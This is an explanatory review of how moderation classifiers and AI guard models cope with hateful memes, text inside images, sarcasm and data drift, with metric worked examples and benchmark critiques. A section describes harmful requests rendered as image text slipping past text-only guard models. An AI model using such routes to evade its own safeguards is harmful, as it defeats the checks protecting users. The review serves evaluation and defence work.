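# How well content classifiers cope with text in images, memes, sarcasm and change over time

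## What moderation classifiers do and where memes give them trouble

A moderation classifier is a model that scores content for a kind of harm, such as hate, harassment or graphic violence. Social media platforms run classifiers on posts because there are too many for people to review. AI developers run them on users' messages to a chatbot and on the chatbot's replies, and classifiers used this way are called guard models. Both kinds tend to do badly when the harmful words are inside an image, when the hostility is ironic, or when the content is newer than the model's training data.

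Memes can combine all of these difficulties. A meme is a reused image, usually with a caption, whose meaning depends on the picture, the words and references that its audience shares. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook's AI group, gives the stock example. The sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless on its own, but the sentence printed on the photograph means that somebody stinks. To understand the insult, a viewer has to notice the animal, remember that skunks smell bad, and reverse the compliment. With roses in place of the skunk, the compliment is sincere again. *Hate Speech in Pixels* (2019), an early attempt to detect offensive memes, described the same pattern in real hate speech, where the picture and the words are typically neutral or even funny separately but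 hateful together.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier's raw output is a number, usually between 0 and 1. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers returns one such number for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Its guide shows a still from a war film that gets a violence score above 0.8. Somebody has to choose a threshold to decide whether that score is enough to remove the picture. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95.

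A small example shows how researchers grade a classifier. Suppose it scores ten posts. The four hateful posts score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, and the six harmless ones score 0.70, 0.55, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

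| Threshold | Posts flagged | Hateful posts among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Both rows have the same F1, but users would notice the difference. The lower threshold catches most of the hate but flags two harmless posts. The higher one flags no harmless posts but misses half the hate. An F1 score reported without precision and recall can therefore hide how many errors of each kind a classifier makes, which is what a platform most needs to know.

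AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. Google's *Classification* explains it as the chance that a random positive example, here a hateful post, gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, four hateful and six harmless posts make 24 pairs. If the hateful post has the higher score in 20 of them, AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some papers multiply the figure by 100.

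*TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for detecting hateful memes, leaves AUROC out of its results because AUROC pools all possible thresholds, while a deployed system runs at only one. That is a fair objection for deployed systems, but AUROC is still useful for comparing two models before anyone has picked a threshold. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that a classifier gets right, is a poor guide when harm is rare. If one post in a hundred is hateful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Google advises against using accuracy for such unbalanced data.

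### Four designs, and where each loses the skunk

The simplest design is a text classifier. Software cuts a post into words or pieces of words, an encoder turns those into lists of numbers that capture how the words relate to one another, and a final layer turns the numbers into a score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a service that scores comments in this way for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, so that publishers can warn commenters or help moderators review comments. To train a text classifier, people label many examples, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the model is never given the written policy. The classifier has to infer the rule from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. If most of those examples contain slurs,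 it will learn to detect slurs.

This design fails on the skunk meme because the classifier takes only text as input. If a user types the sentence as a caption beside the photograph, the classifier scores it as a compliment. If the sentence appears only in the image, it arrives as pixels, so the classifier has no text to score.

A service that accepts images can still have this gap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists which kinds of input each of the model's categories covers. The categories for violence, self-harm and most sexual content cover text and images, but those for hate and harassment cover only text. According to the service's guide, an image sent without accompanying text gets a score of 0 in the text-only categories, so a meme uploaded only as an image file gets a hate score of 0, whatever its caption. A developer could mistake that score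 for a finding that the meme isn't hateful unless they also check the field that lists which inputs the score applies to.

The obvious fix is to run optical character recognition (OCR) before the text classifier. OCR software finds the writing in a picture and converts it to text. Decorative lettering, a busy background or words split across the picture can garble that text before it reaches the classifier. Kiela and colleagues deliberately kept this problem out of their collection. They rebuilt each meme with a tool that recorded the caption, and they supply the caption as clean text, so results on their data are weak evidence of how well a system copes with OCR errors. Even a perfect transcript would not be enough for the skunk meme, because it would contain "love the way you smell today" but not the skunk.

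A third design keeps both halves. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for the words, and the system then fuses the two. How it fuses them matters a good deal:

- In late fusion, a picture model and a text model each produce a score, and the system averages the scores. If the photograph gets 0.02 for hate and the sentence gets 0.04, the average is 0.03. No average of two low scores is high, so this method cannot find an insult that exists only in the combination.
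- In middle fusion, the system joins the two lists of numbers end to end and feeds them to a small network, which can in principle learn that certain pairings are bad.
- In early fusion, picture and words pass through many layers of the same network together, so that the representation of "smell" can change because there is a skunk in the picture.

Kiela and colleagues compared these methods on memes chosen so that neither the text nor the image alone would reveal much. A text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 69.0 out of 100. Late fusion reached 69.3 and middle fusion 67.8, so adding the image brought practically no improvement. The best early-fusion model reached 75.4. These are 2020 models and their absolute scores are out of date, but the reason early fusion did better still applies to any system that combines its evidence too late.

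Newer systems combine text and image in other ways. Koushik and colleagues built one that uses cross-attention, in which the text representation draws on the image features most relevant to it, and vice versa. Before that step, another model writes captions that describe the picture and its cultural references. The captions help because even a system with ideal fusion will miss the insult if its image encoder registers a small black-and-white animal and nothing in the system connects that animal with a bad smell.

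In the fourth design, a vision-language model makes the whole judgement. It takes images and text together and answers in text. An operator writes the policy in ordinary language and sends it with each item. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, formally defines the input as the content x and a policy P = {r₁, …, rₙ}, which is a list of rules. The output is a verdict of safe or unsafe, the rule that the content breaks, and, if the operator wants it, the reasoning. The model has a slow mode, in which it goes through the policy rule by rule before answering, and a fast mode, in which it gives the verdict straight away.

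This is the only one of the four designs that can change its verdict on an item without retraining. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of a sexual image that passes when the policy permits sexual content; a stricter policy would block it. The skunk meme shows why the wording of the rules matters. It is mean, but it attacks "you" and no particular group, so it is not hate speech under the definition Kiela and colleagues use, which requires an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. A rule against harassment might catch it, but a policy with only a hate rule should let it through. The *SingGuard* team states that the model may label a risk safe if no rule covers it.

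A vision-language model can misread a meme's caption, fail to connect the caption to the picture, or connect them correctly but find no rule that applies. It can also follow its training instead of the rule it was given. On a test where the active rules change from item to item, *SingGuard* reports 74% accuracy, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model.

OpenAI still uses some older classifier designs alongside its policy-following model, which takes a lot of time and computing power. It found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform that model. In some areas the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to the slower model, so a meme they don't flag never reaches it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that the openly released versions are text-only, so using them on memes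 requires OCR or a written description of the picture first.

Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, argue that something similar happens inside a commercial product. They sent about 500 memes from the Facebook collection to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which refused to process 144 of them. When they sent those 144 pictures without the captions, the model refused 72 again, and they attributed the other 72 original refusals to the text. They conclude that separate filters for pictures and for words act before the model can consider the two together. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. They never sent the captions alone, so the combination may have triggered the refusal in the 72 cases where the picture alone was accepted, and a refusal does not show which component produced it. The paper's table of errors also adds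 up to 487 memes, while its text gives 343.

### Sarcasm and implicit hate

The skunk caption is also sarcastic. Sarcasm is wording whose intended meaning differs from or reverses its literal meaning, usually to mock. Here the term also covers irony used to mock. Scholars disagree about where irony ends and sarcasm begins. Taylor (2017), in *The relationship between irony and sarcasm*, quotes an earlier statement that there is no consensus on whether the two are essentially the same thing. Dynel (2017), in *Academics vs. American scriptwriters vs. academics*, compares linguists' competing definitions with how ordinary speakers use the words.

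This dispute matters in practice because people have to label the data. In *SarcasTraps*, a study of Turkish hate speech, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) note that some authors treat sarcasm as a kind of irony and others treat it as separate, and that Turkish has no exact equivalent of the English word. They told their annotators to work out what the writer meant before deciding whether that meaning was hateful. Three native speakers agreed less about sarcasm (0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about hate (0.76). Two datasets labelled for sarcasm may well contain different things.

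Implicit hate is hostility to a group expressed without slurs or openly hateful words. *Latent Hatred* (2021), which introduced a large collection of such posts from Twitter, defines it by coded or indirect language such as sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution. It puts the proportion of expletives in its hateful class at 3.2%, so a classifier that relies on profanity has very little to detect. Implicit hate and sarcasm overlap, but plenty of sarcasm is harmless, and a hate group's code word need not be sarcastic.

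### Three ways for the data to change

A classifier is trained on a fixed collection of posts and is then applied to new posts every day. Distribution shift is any difference between the training posts and the new ones. If x is a post and y is its correct label, a shift has occurred when the joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each kind of post occurs with each label, is no longer what it was in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) both follow a scheme by Moreno-Torres and colleagues that separates three main forms of shift, which can occur together.

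Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct label for any given post stays the same. For example, a new meme format may spread and people may use it for the same old insults. A human moderator would label these memes as before, but the classifier has not been trained on the format.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the share of harmful items, p(y), while hateful posts and harmless posts each look the way they always did. For example, a terrorist attack may bring a wave of hate that later subsides. Label shift can change precision and F1 even when every post keeps the same score. Suppose the harmless posts among the ten from earlier become ten times as common, so that there are now sixty of them and twenty score above 0.5. Recall is still 0.75 and AUROC is still 0.83, but precision drops from 0.60 to 3 in 23, about 0.13, and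 F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.22. A fall in F1 from one year to the next therefore can't be attributed to the classifier until label shift has been ruled out.

In the third form, concept shift, the correct label for the same item, p(y|x), changes. For example, if a hate group adopts a harmless cartoon character as its badge, a picture that was innocent last year can be a hate symbol this year. A platform that rewrites its rules also changes the correct labels, and does so immediately. *Shift Happens* counts concept shift among the hardest changes to adapt to, because the relation between content and label has changed in an unknown way. A rule change is easier to handle, at least for a model that takes the written policy as input, because the operator can edit the text. A conventional classifier needs new labels and new training. When a symbol acquires a new meaning but the policy stays the same,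 the policy doesn't help either kind of model.

Real moderation data rarely divide so neatly. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, list coded language, new targets and deliberate evasion among the causes of declining classifier performance. Coded language can change the inputs, through newly invented spellings, or the correct label, when an innocent word takes on a hostile sense. Xin, Cai and colleagues also warn that abuse of one group can rise while the overall statistics of the text barely change. The classifier itself can also change. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, so a threshold tuned on last year's scores may need retuning.

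Researchers study these failures in several ways. Some build sets of matched memes that include benign confounders, which are harmless versions of a hateful meme with only the picture or only the caption changed. Others alter the words inside an image, or compare a classifier's results on ironic and literal hostility. To study change over time, researchers use time splits, in which all the training data are older than the test data, for both text and memes. Other studies audit systems already in use or test remedies.

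## Benchmarks built from matched memes

If most training memes that contain the word "black" or "white" are hateful, a classifier can learn to flag those words and ignore the picture. A test set with the same pattern won't reveal the problem, because the classifier will still label most of those memes correctly. Kiela and colleagues built Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset in 2020 to expose such shortcuts. For each hateful meme, their annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. The dataset also includes these altered memes, called benign confounders.

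The team began with over a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States and filtered them down to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators then removed memes that were not in English, memes that broke other rules (on nudity or calls to violence, for example) and memes with slurs, because a slur makes the text hateful on its own. About 46,000 remained. Nobody knew who had made the originals, so annotators rebuilt each meme on a licensed stock photograph that preserved its meaning, and dropped the meme if they couldn't find one. Other annotators rated the results, and the team then sought confounders for the hateful memes. The finished set has 10,000 memes, which took annotators an average of 27 minutes each.

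### Why one input is not enough

A text-only classifier must give the same score to a picture of a skunk captioned "love the way you smell today" and a picture of roses with the same caption, so it gets one of them wrong. An image-only classifier must likewise give the skunk picture the same score with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell", so it also gets one of the two skunk memes wrong.

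The mix of the test set puts a number on this. Imagine a text-only classifier that flags every caption taken from a hateful meme and nothing else:

| Kind of meme | Share of test set | Verdict of the imaginary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% | Right |
| Hateful in one part alone (nearly always the words) | 10% | Right |
| Caption of a hateful meme, harmless new picture | 20% | Wrong |
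| Picture of a hateful meme, harmless new caption | 20% | Right |
| Other harmless memes | 10% | Right |

This text-only classifier has an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.83. No text-only classifier can beat those scores if the test set includes each confounder together with its original. Real ones do far worse, because a compliment about somebody's smell contains no sign that it came from an insult.

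In the first experiments, image-only classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, with accuracies of about 52 or 53% and AUROCs of 54 to 58 out of 100. BERT, a widely used text encoder, classified 62.8% of the memes correctly. The best early-fusion model reached 69.5% accuracy, and trained annotators reached 84.7%.

BERT's performance on datasets without confounders gives a rough idea of how much the confounders matter. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained BERT on two such datasets, HarMeme, which contains memes about COVID-19, and PrideMM, which covers the LGBTQ+ movement. Its AUROC was 82.6 on HarMeme and 78.0 on PrideMM, compared with 69.0 on Hateful Memes. The datasets also differ in subject, so the confounders may not account for the whole gap.

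### What a solved pair proves

The skunk and roses versions differ only in the picture, so if a classifier flags the first and passes the second, the picture must have made the difference. An average score on unmatched memes can't show this. But a classifier that flags every picture of a skunk would also get this pair right, so the benchmark includes a skunk with a harmless caption, which such a classifier would wrongly flag.

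Kiela and colleagues argue that a system has to be multimodal to solve the task. It does need both inputs, but it does not have to relate them to each other. Suppose a classifier gives 1 point for a skunk, 1 point for a remark about how somebody smells, and nothing for roses or facts about animals, and flags any total above 1.5. The insult scores 2 and each of the two confounders scores 1, so the classifier gets all three memes right just by adding points. Correct answers on all three therefore do not rule out this method, although it may be hard to learn in practice, since the late-fusion model of 2020 did hardly better than text alone.

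Four memes would rule it out, if each picture and each caption appeared once in an insult and once in a compliment:

| | "love the way you smell today" | "you smell nothing like this" |
|---|---|---|
| **Skunk** | Insult | Compliment |
| **Roses** | Compliment | Insult |

If a classifier adds a picture score to a caption score, the two insults have the same total as the two compliments, because each pair uses each picture and each caption once. The classifier therefore cannot score both insults above the threshold and both compliments below it. Hateful Memes does not have this crossed design.

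An overall score also doesn't show how often a model gets a meme and its confounders all right, which is the informative number. *MARMOT* (2021), a paper on combining images and text, notes that the released data do not mark which memes are confounders, so anyone who wants to calculate this number has to reconstruct the groups first. Matching also makes a new shortcut possible, since a contestant who notices two test memes with the same caption can guess that their labels differ. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning entry in Facebook's competition exploited a statistical bias left by the way the dataset was made.

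### Scores in 2026

The *SingGuard* team tested both guard models and general vision-language models on Hateful Memes. It gave them only the image, so the models had to read the caption themselves, which the models of 2020 did not. Some of the F1 scores:

| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | General | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 0.872 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Guard | 0.868 |
| SingGuard-8B | Guard | 0.857 |
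| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.806 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 0.674 |

Flagging every meme in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67, so by this measure Llama Guard 4 is about as good as no classifier. The top scores are slightly above 0.83, the most a classifier could score from captions alone. In the paper's figures, the two leading general models score above 0.87 on Hateful Memes, and every model does worse on UnsafeBench, a broader collection of unsafe images. These results contradict the paper's text, which says that no model scores above 0.87 and that Hateful Memes is the hardest set in this comparison.

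GPT-5.1 was at least slightly more accurate than the trained annotators, who scored 84.7%. On a balanced test, the error rate cannot exceed 1/F1 − 1, which is 14% for GPT-5.1, so its accuracy was at least 86%.

This comparison needs care because *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result for Qwen3-VL-8B on the Hateful Memes test set. Given the extracted caption and the dataset's definition of hate, the model classified 68.6% of the memes correctly, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reached 74% under those conditions. By the same formula, the F1 of 0.806 that *SingGuard* reports for Qwen3-VL-8B requires an accuracy of at least 76% on a balanced test. The choice of metric therefore cannot explain the gap. The prompts or the test samples must have differed in some way that matters, so a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence here.

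Newer frontier models have done less well on other meme collections. Sharma and Patil asked four of them to label the 354 test memes of HarMeme as harmful or not. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human labels on 79%, GPT-5.5 on 69%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68% and Kimi K2.6 on 62%. Their own small classifier, trained on HarMeme, reached 88%. They conclude that trained classifiers still beat general models at this task, but the comparison favours their classifier. It had learned from thousands of examples what these particular annotators counted as harmful, while the prompt defined harmful content for the general models only as content that "causes harm or has the potential to cause harm".

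*MemeLogos* (2026), which presents another detector of harmful memes, includes a comparison in which GPT-5.5 had a precision of 87% but a recall of only 57%. Most of GPT-5.5's mistakes were therefore harmful memes that it missed.

### Marking the decisive detail

Sharma and Patil also released MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes labelled for hate, harm or sarcasm. Each meme has a note of the one detail that decides its label and an edit that would reverse that label. In one harmless example, the caption "shoot them" appears over boys holding video game controllers, and the proposed edit swaps the controllers for real guns. The edits resemble confounders but exist only as written descriptions. The paper does not test its classifiers on the edited memes, so their scores do not measure whether changing the detail would change the verdict.

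The labels also warrant some caution. GPT-5.5 produced them, three other models checked them, and people reviewed what was left. The part labelled for harm draws partly on HarMeme, where GPT-5.5's labels matched those of the human annotators on only 69% of the test memes. The checks probably removed many of GPT-5.5's mistakes, but they also removed memes on which the models were uncertain, which a moderation team would most want to test.

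The decisive detail is in the text alone for 7,495 of the memes, in the image alone for 1,888 and in both for 512. In the hate part, the text is decisive in 85% of cases. A model could therefore do well on MemeCF even if it is poor at combining images and text. Sharma and Patil's best model has an F1 of 76.9 out of 100 on the hate part, but flagging every meme would give 71. Its AUROC of 78.2, against 69.4 for BERT, is better evidence that it has learned something from the images.

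### Changing the target and keeping the insult

Bhaskar and colleagues built their test set, FBHM, by changing a detail that should not affect a meme's label, whereas a benign confounder changes one that should reverse it. They made 500 base memes and ten versions of each, identical except for the group named: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. All ten versions have the same label, so if a classifier flags the one about Jews and passes the one about immigrants, the group's name has changed its decision.

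The memes also cover 25 "functions", which are ways of expressing hate or of looking hateful without being so. In some hateful memes, colour codes such as FFFFFF and 000000 stand for white and Black people. Others say that people must not be against a group, then add that it is "opposite day". The harmless functions include counterspeech, which repeats hateful words to reject them.

Bhaskar and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every meme would score 40 out of 100.

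| Model | Hateful Memes | FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 68.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 |

The drop is large, and Bhaskar and colleagues take it as proof that models learn shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as biases about particular groups. But the first two rows make shortcuts learned from Hateful Memes an unlikely cause, because Qwen does just as badly on FBHM without any training on Hateful Memes. That training added nearly six points on the Hateful Memes test and nothing on FBHM, which fits a simpler explanation, that these kinds of meme are hard and training on Hateful Memes does not help models classify them. Counting how often the verdict changes among the ten versions of a meme would measure bias about groups directly, but an average over all memes cannot show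 those changes.

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked into why a model misses hateful memes. They sampled 50 verdicts of each kind from their best system, a version of Qwen whose internal activations they had adjusted using 500 FBHM memes. They then covered parts of each meme and ran the model again. One annotator judged what each verdict had depended on.

| Verdict | Changed when something was covered | Changed both by covering words and by covering picture |
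|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 8 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Hateful, missed | 33 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Harmless, passed | 27 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Harmless, flagged | 19 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

For 27 of the 50 missed memes, covering some of the words corrected the verdict, and so did covering some of the picture. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model had combined the words and picture but relied on the friendly surface meaning. Covering almost anything also seems to push this model towards flagging, which would explain part of the pattern. Verdicts of "not hateful" changed in 60 of 100 cases, and verdicts of "hateful" in only 27. Still, covering the words and covering the picture each separately changed the verdict more than twice as often for the missed memes as for the harmless ones that the model rightly passed. That difference supports their account, though it comes from a single adjusted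 model.

### From one meme collection to another

A classifier that has learned to recognise hate in memes should also work on someone else's collection. Sharma and Patil trained four specialised classifiers on PrideMM and tested them on Hateful Memes, where their F1 scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.64. Their own model did best, but its AUROC dropped from 84 on PrideMM to 63 on Hateful Memes (random guessing would score 50). They write that what it has learned "transfers well under domain shift", which is hard to reconcile with a drop that large.

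PrideMM concerns one social movement, while Hateful Memes covers religion, race, disability and more, and also has confounders. Because the test changes both things at once, the result doesn't show whether errors come from unfamiliar subjects or from a failure to combine picture and words.

Larger models with broad prior training seem to lose less performance when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MAMI, a collection about misogyny, and it scored a macro-F1 of 70.2 on Hateful Memes, compared with 74.1 when trained on Hateful Memes itself. But it scored 68.3 without training on either dataset, so most of the 70.2 probably came from its prior training.

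### Memes in other languages

Hateful Memes is in English and draws on American groups. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Web Conference 2026), Wang, Ren and colleagues tested vision-language models on existing collections in Arabic, Bengali, German, Italian and Spanish, along with English memes from Hateful Memes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on average, with macro-F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.76 when the instructions were in English. The scores can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty, because the collections differ in their labels and in how much hate they contain. For example, 13% of the Arabic memes are hateful, compared with half of the Italian ones.

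One part of the study works like a matched test, although the six collections are not matched with one another. Wang and colleagues machine-translated each caption into the other languages, kept the picture the same and ran the models again. They report that every model scored lower after translation. In an Arabic example, someone complains to a partner in words that amount to "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take it as harmless exaggeration, but the literal English pairs "hate" with a protected group, and the model flagged it.

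Wang and colleagues blame the loss of cultural meaning, and the example supports them. Another possible cause is that the words inside the picture stayed in the original language, so the model received a caption in one language and an image in another. Scores on German memes fell even though native speakers gave the German-to-English translations full marks for meaning. This is weak evidence for the language mismatch, because the German collection has only 179 memes.

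The paper's abstract also recommends writing the instructions in the language of the meme, but its results are mixed. Without examples in the prompt, average scores fell for four of the six models in the main comparison when the instructions switched from English to the meme's language, and GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.62 to 0.55. With one example per label, four of the six models did better with instructions in the meme's language than in English.

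### Memes as people post them

Matched memes are kept simple by design. Hateful Memes supplies the caption as clean text, and nearly every item is a photograph with words laid over it. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues compared the dataset with memes found online. They collected 2,840 memes from the image-sharing site Pinterest, using search terms such as "sexist memes" and "wholesome memes" as rough labels. About 15% were text on a plain background, and 7% were screenshots, often of conversations.

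They then ran classifiers trained on Hateful Memes in three conditions, with these F1 scores for hate:

| Classifier | Hateful Memes, clean captions | Hateful Memes, OCR captions | Pinterest, OCR captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Late fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| CLIP image features | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The first and second columns use the same memes and labels, so OCR errors alone lowered the text classifier's score by nearly nine points. Between the second and third columns, the memes, layouts and label quality all change, and any of these could explain the late-fusion model's further loss. The score of CLIP, an image encoder trained on some 400 million pictures with text from the internet, did not drop. CLIP takes no separate caption that OCR could garble, and encoders of this kind can recognize some of the words in a picture.

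All of these models performed poorly. Because 37% of the memes were labelled hateful, flagging every meme would have given an F1 of 0.54, and only CLIP scored higher. The study is better evidence about the benchmark than about how a current model would perform on Pinterest.

Even with better OCR, a benchmark score would not predict performance on a platform, where hateful memes are much rarer than in a balanced test. A classifier that catches 85% of hateful memes and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones has a precision of 85% on a balanced test, but only about 5% if one meme in a hundred is hateful. The 5% estimate is probably too low, because most harmless memes on a platform are not near-copies of hateful ones and should be easier to classify correctly. Recall could also differ, because Hateful Memes removed slurs, which are the easiest hate to catch. Measuring precision and recall on a platform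 requires labelling a random sample of what users post.

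## Experiments that alter the words inside an image

To isolate the effect of putting words in an image, a test must score the same message twice, changing only the form in which the classifier receives it.

### The same request as characters and as pixels

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest version of this test. They sent three guard models 100 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark, first as ordinary text and then as the same undisguised words in plain lettering on an image. Each image came with the same sentence of text, which asked the chatbot to answer the question in the picture.

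| Guard model | Accepts | Flagged as characters | Flagged as pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text and images | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B scored zero because they have no image input, and the test software drops the picture before it calls them. They receive only the fixed sentence, which is harmless, so each guard gave the same reasonable verdict 100 times and would have done so for any other requests. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 200 harmless requests in image form, and the two guards flagged none of those either. OpenAI's moderation service has the same kind of gap when it gives a hate score of 0 to a meme sent only as an image.

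The results on harmless requests also make WildGuard's perfect score on characters less impressive. When the requests were given as ordinary text, WildGuard flagged 78 of the 100 included to provoke false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 10. Llama Guard missed 19 harmful requests but was much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

A company that tested only its whole system might not notice that its guard could not read images. When the harmful requests were in image form, a system that paired one chatbot with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100, and all 91 refusals came from the chatbot's own safety training. With GuardReasoner-VL as the guard, the system refused all 100, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals.

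The difference matters more when the chatbot is less cautious. Without a guard, Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in image form. It did so for 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and for 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. Images can also weaken a chatbot's own caution. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that written safety instructions protected three models less well when the harmful request was in an image.

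A guard that accepts images may still fail to detect harm in them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one such guard had an F1 of 0.48 out of 100 on a set of harmful images. *SingGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision, which is related to the text-only model above, had an F1 of 0.25 out of 100 on pictures of weapons and 19 out of 100 on pictures of violence.

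### Captions with errors

Many meme detectors receive the caption in two forms, as a transcript and as lettering in the picture. In *Rainbow Noise*, Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025) damaged the transcript and the picture, separately and together, and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 1,003 test memes from PrideMM, the collection about the LGBTQ+ movement, and tested two small detectors trained on that collection, MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2.

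The experiment altered each transcript with spelling errors, character changes chosen to mislead a classifier, meaningless added phrases, or translation into another language and back. It altered each picture with faint noise computed to mislead image models, ordinary faults such as blur, or a mixture of mild edits. The words printed in the pictures stayed the same, so the experiment imitates a faulty transcript more than a meme with altered lettering.

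Tong and colleagues also added a "text denoising adapter" to MemeBLIP2. If x is the list of numbers that represents the caption, the adapter replaces it with

y = x + s · g · MLP(LayerNorm(x)).

Here the MLP, a small neural network, proposes a correction to a rescaled copy of x. The gate g is a number between 0 and 1, computed from x, that controls how much of the correction to apply, and s is a learned scale. Ideally the gate would be near 0 for clean captions and near 1 for noisy ones. (During training the model also randomly drops parts of the correction, a standard precaution against overfitting.)

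| Detector | Accuracy on clean memes | Average accuracy over the 12 combinations | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemeCLIP | 74.4% | 71.3% | 3.9% |
| MemeBLIP2 | 75.7% | 72.0% | 4.9% |
| MemeBLIP2 with adapter | 73.0% | 70.9% | 2.8% |

The paper concludes that the adapter makes MemeBLIP2 the most robust of the three. Its accuracy drops least under noise, but it starts 2.7 points below plain MemeBLIP2 and remains lower on average. The plain version was more accurate in nine of the twelve noisy conditions, so an operator who cared about correct verdicts would leave the adapter out. It is unclear how the gate could have learned to recognise noise, since the training data contained no noisy captions.

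The smaller differences in this study are not reliable. With about 1,000 test memes, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. MemeBLIP2's accuracy on clean memes is 76.8% in one of the paper's tables and 75.7% in another. Translating captions back and forth lowered its accuracy to 71.9% with clean pictures but only to about 74% with damaged ones, although damaging the pictures should not improve accuracy.

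GPT-4.1, which the team tested for comparison, scored 73.8% on clean memes and between 72.0% and 74.8% on altered ones. The paper suggests that some distortions help the model focus, but chance would explain gains of about one point. It seems safe to conclude that moderate noise lowered these detectors' accuracy by only a few points. The lowest score was 66.4%, for MemeCLIP.

### Captions that never arrive

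OCR on real memes can be much worse than that. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) ran three free OCR programs on memes about COVID-19 and US politics. The best program had a word error rate of 0.52 and the worst had 0.81. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true caption. A large platform may well have better software.

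They then withheld the transcript from part of the COVID-19 test set and compared MOMENTA, an earlier detector, with two versions of their own model. The "fused" version combines caption and picture before classifying the meme. The "separate" version passes the caption and the picture separately through the same small network and adds the two scores. If there is no caption, it uses the picture's score alone.

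| F1 out of 100, by share of memes with a transcript | 100% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENTA | 80.8 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| Fused version | 80.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 17.3 |
| Separate version | 78.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 61.0 |
| Imaginary classifier that flags nothing without a transcript | 80.8 | 66.5 | 53.9 | 14.7 |

To help interpret the other rows, the last row gives the calculated score of a classifier that has a precision and recall of 0.808 on memes with transcripts and never flags a meme without one. If a share *a* of the memes have transcripts, its precision stays at 0.808, its recall is 0.808*a*, and its F1 is 1.616*a*/(1 + *a*). The fused version scores only slightly better than this, so it probably let through nearly every harmful meme without a transcript. An operator would get no warning, because those memes would look harmless.

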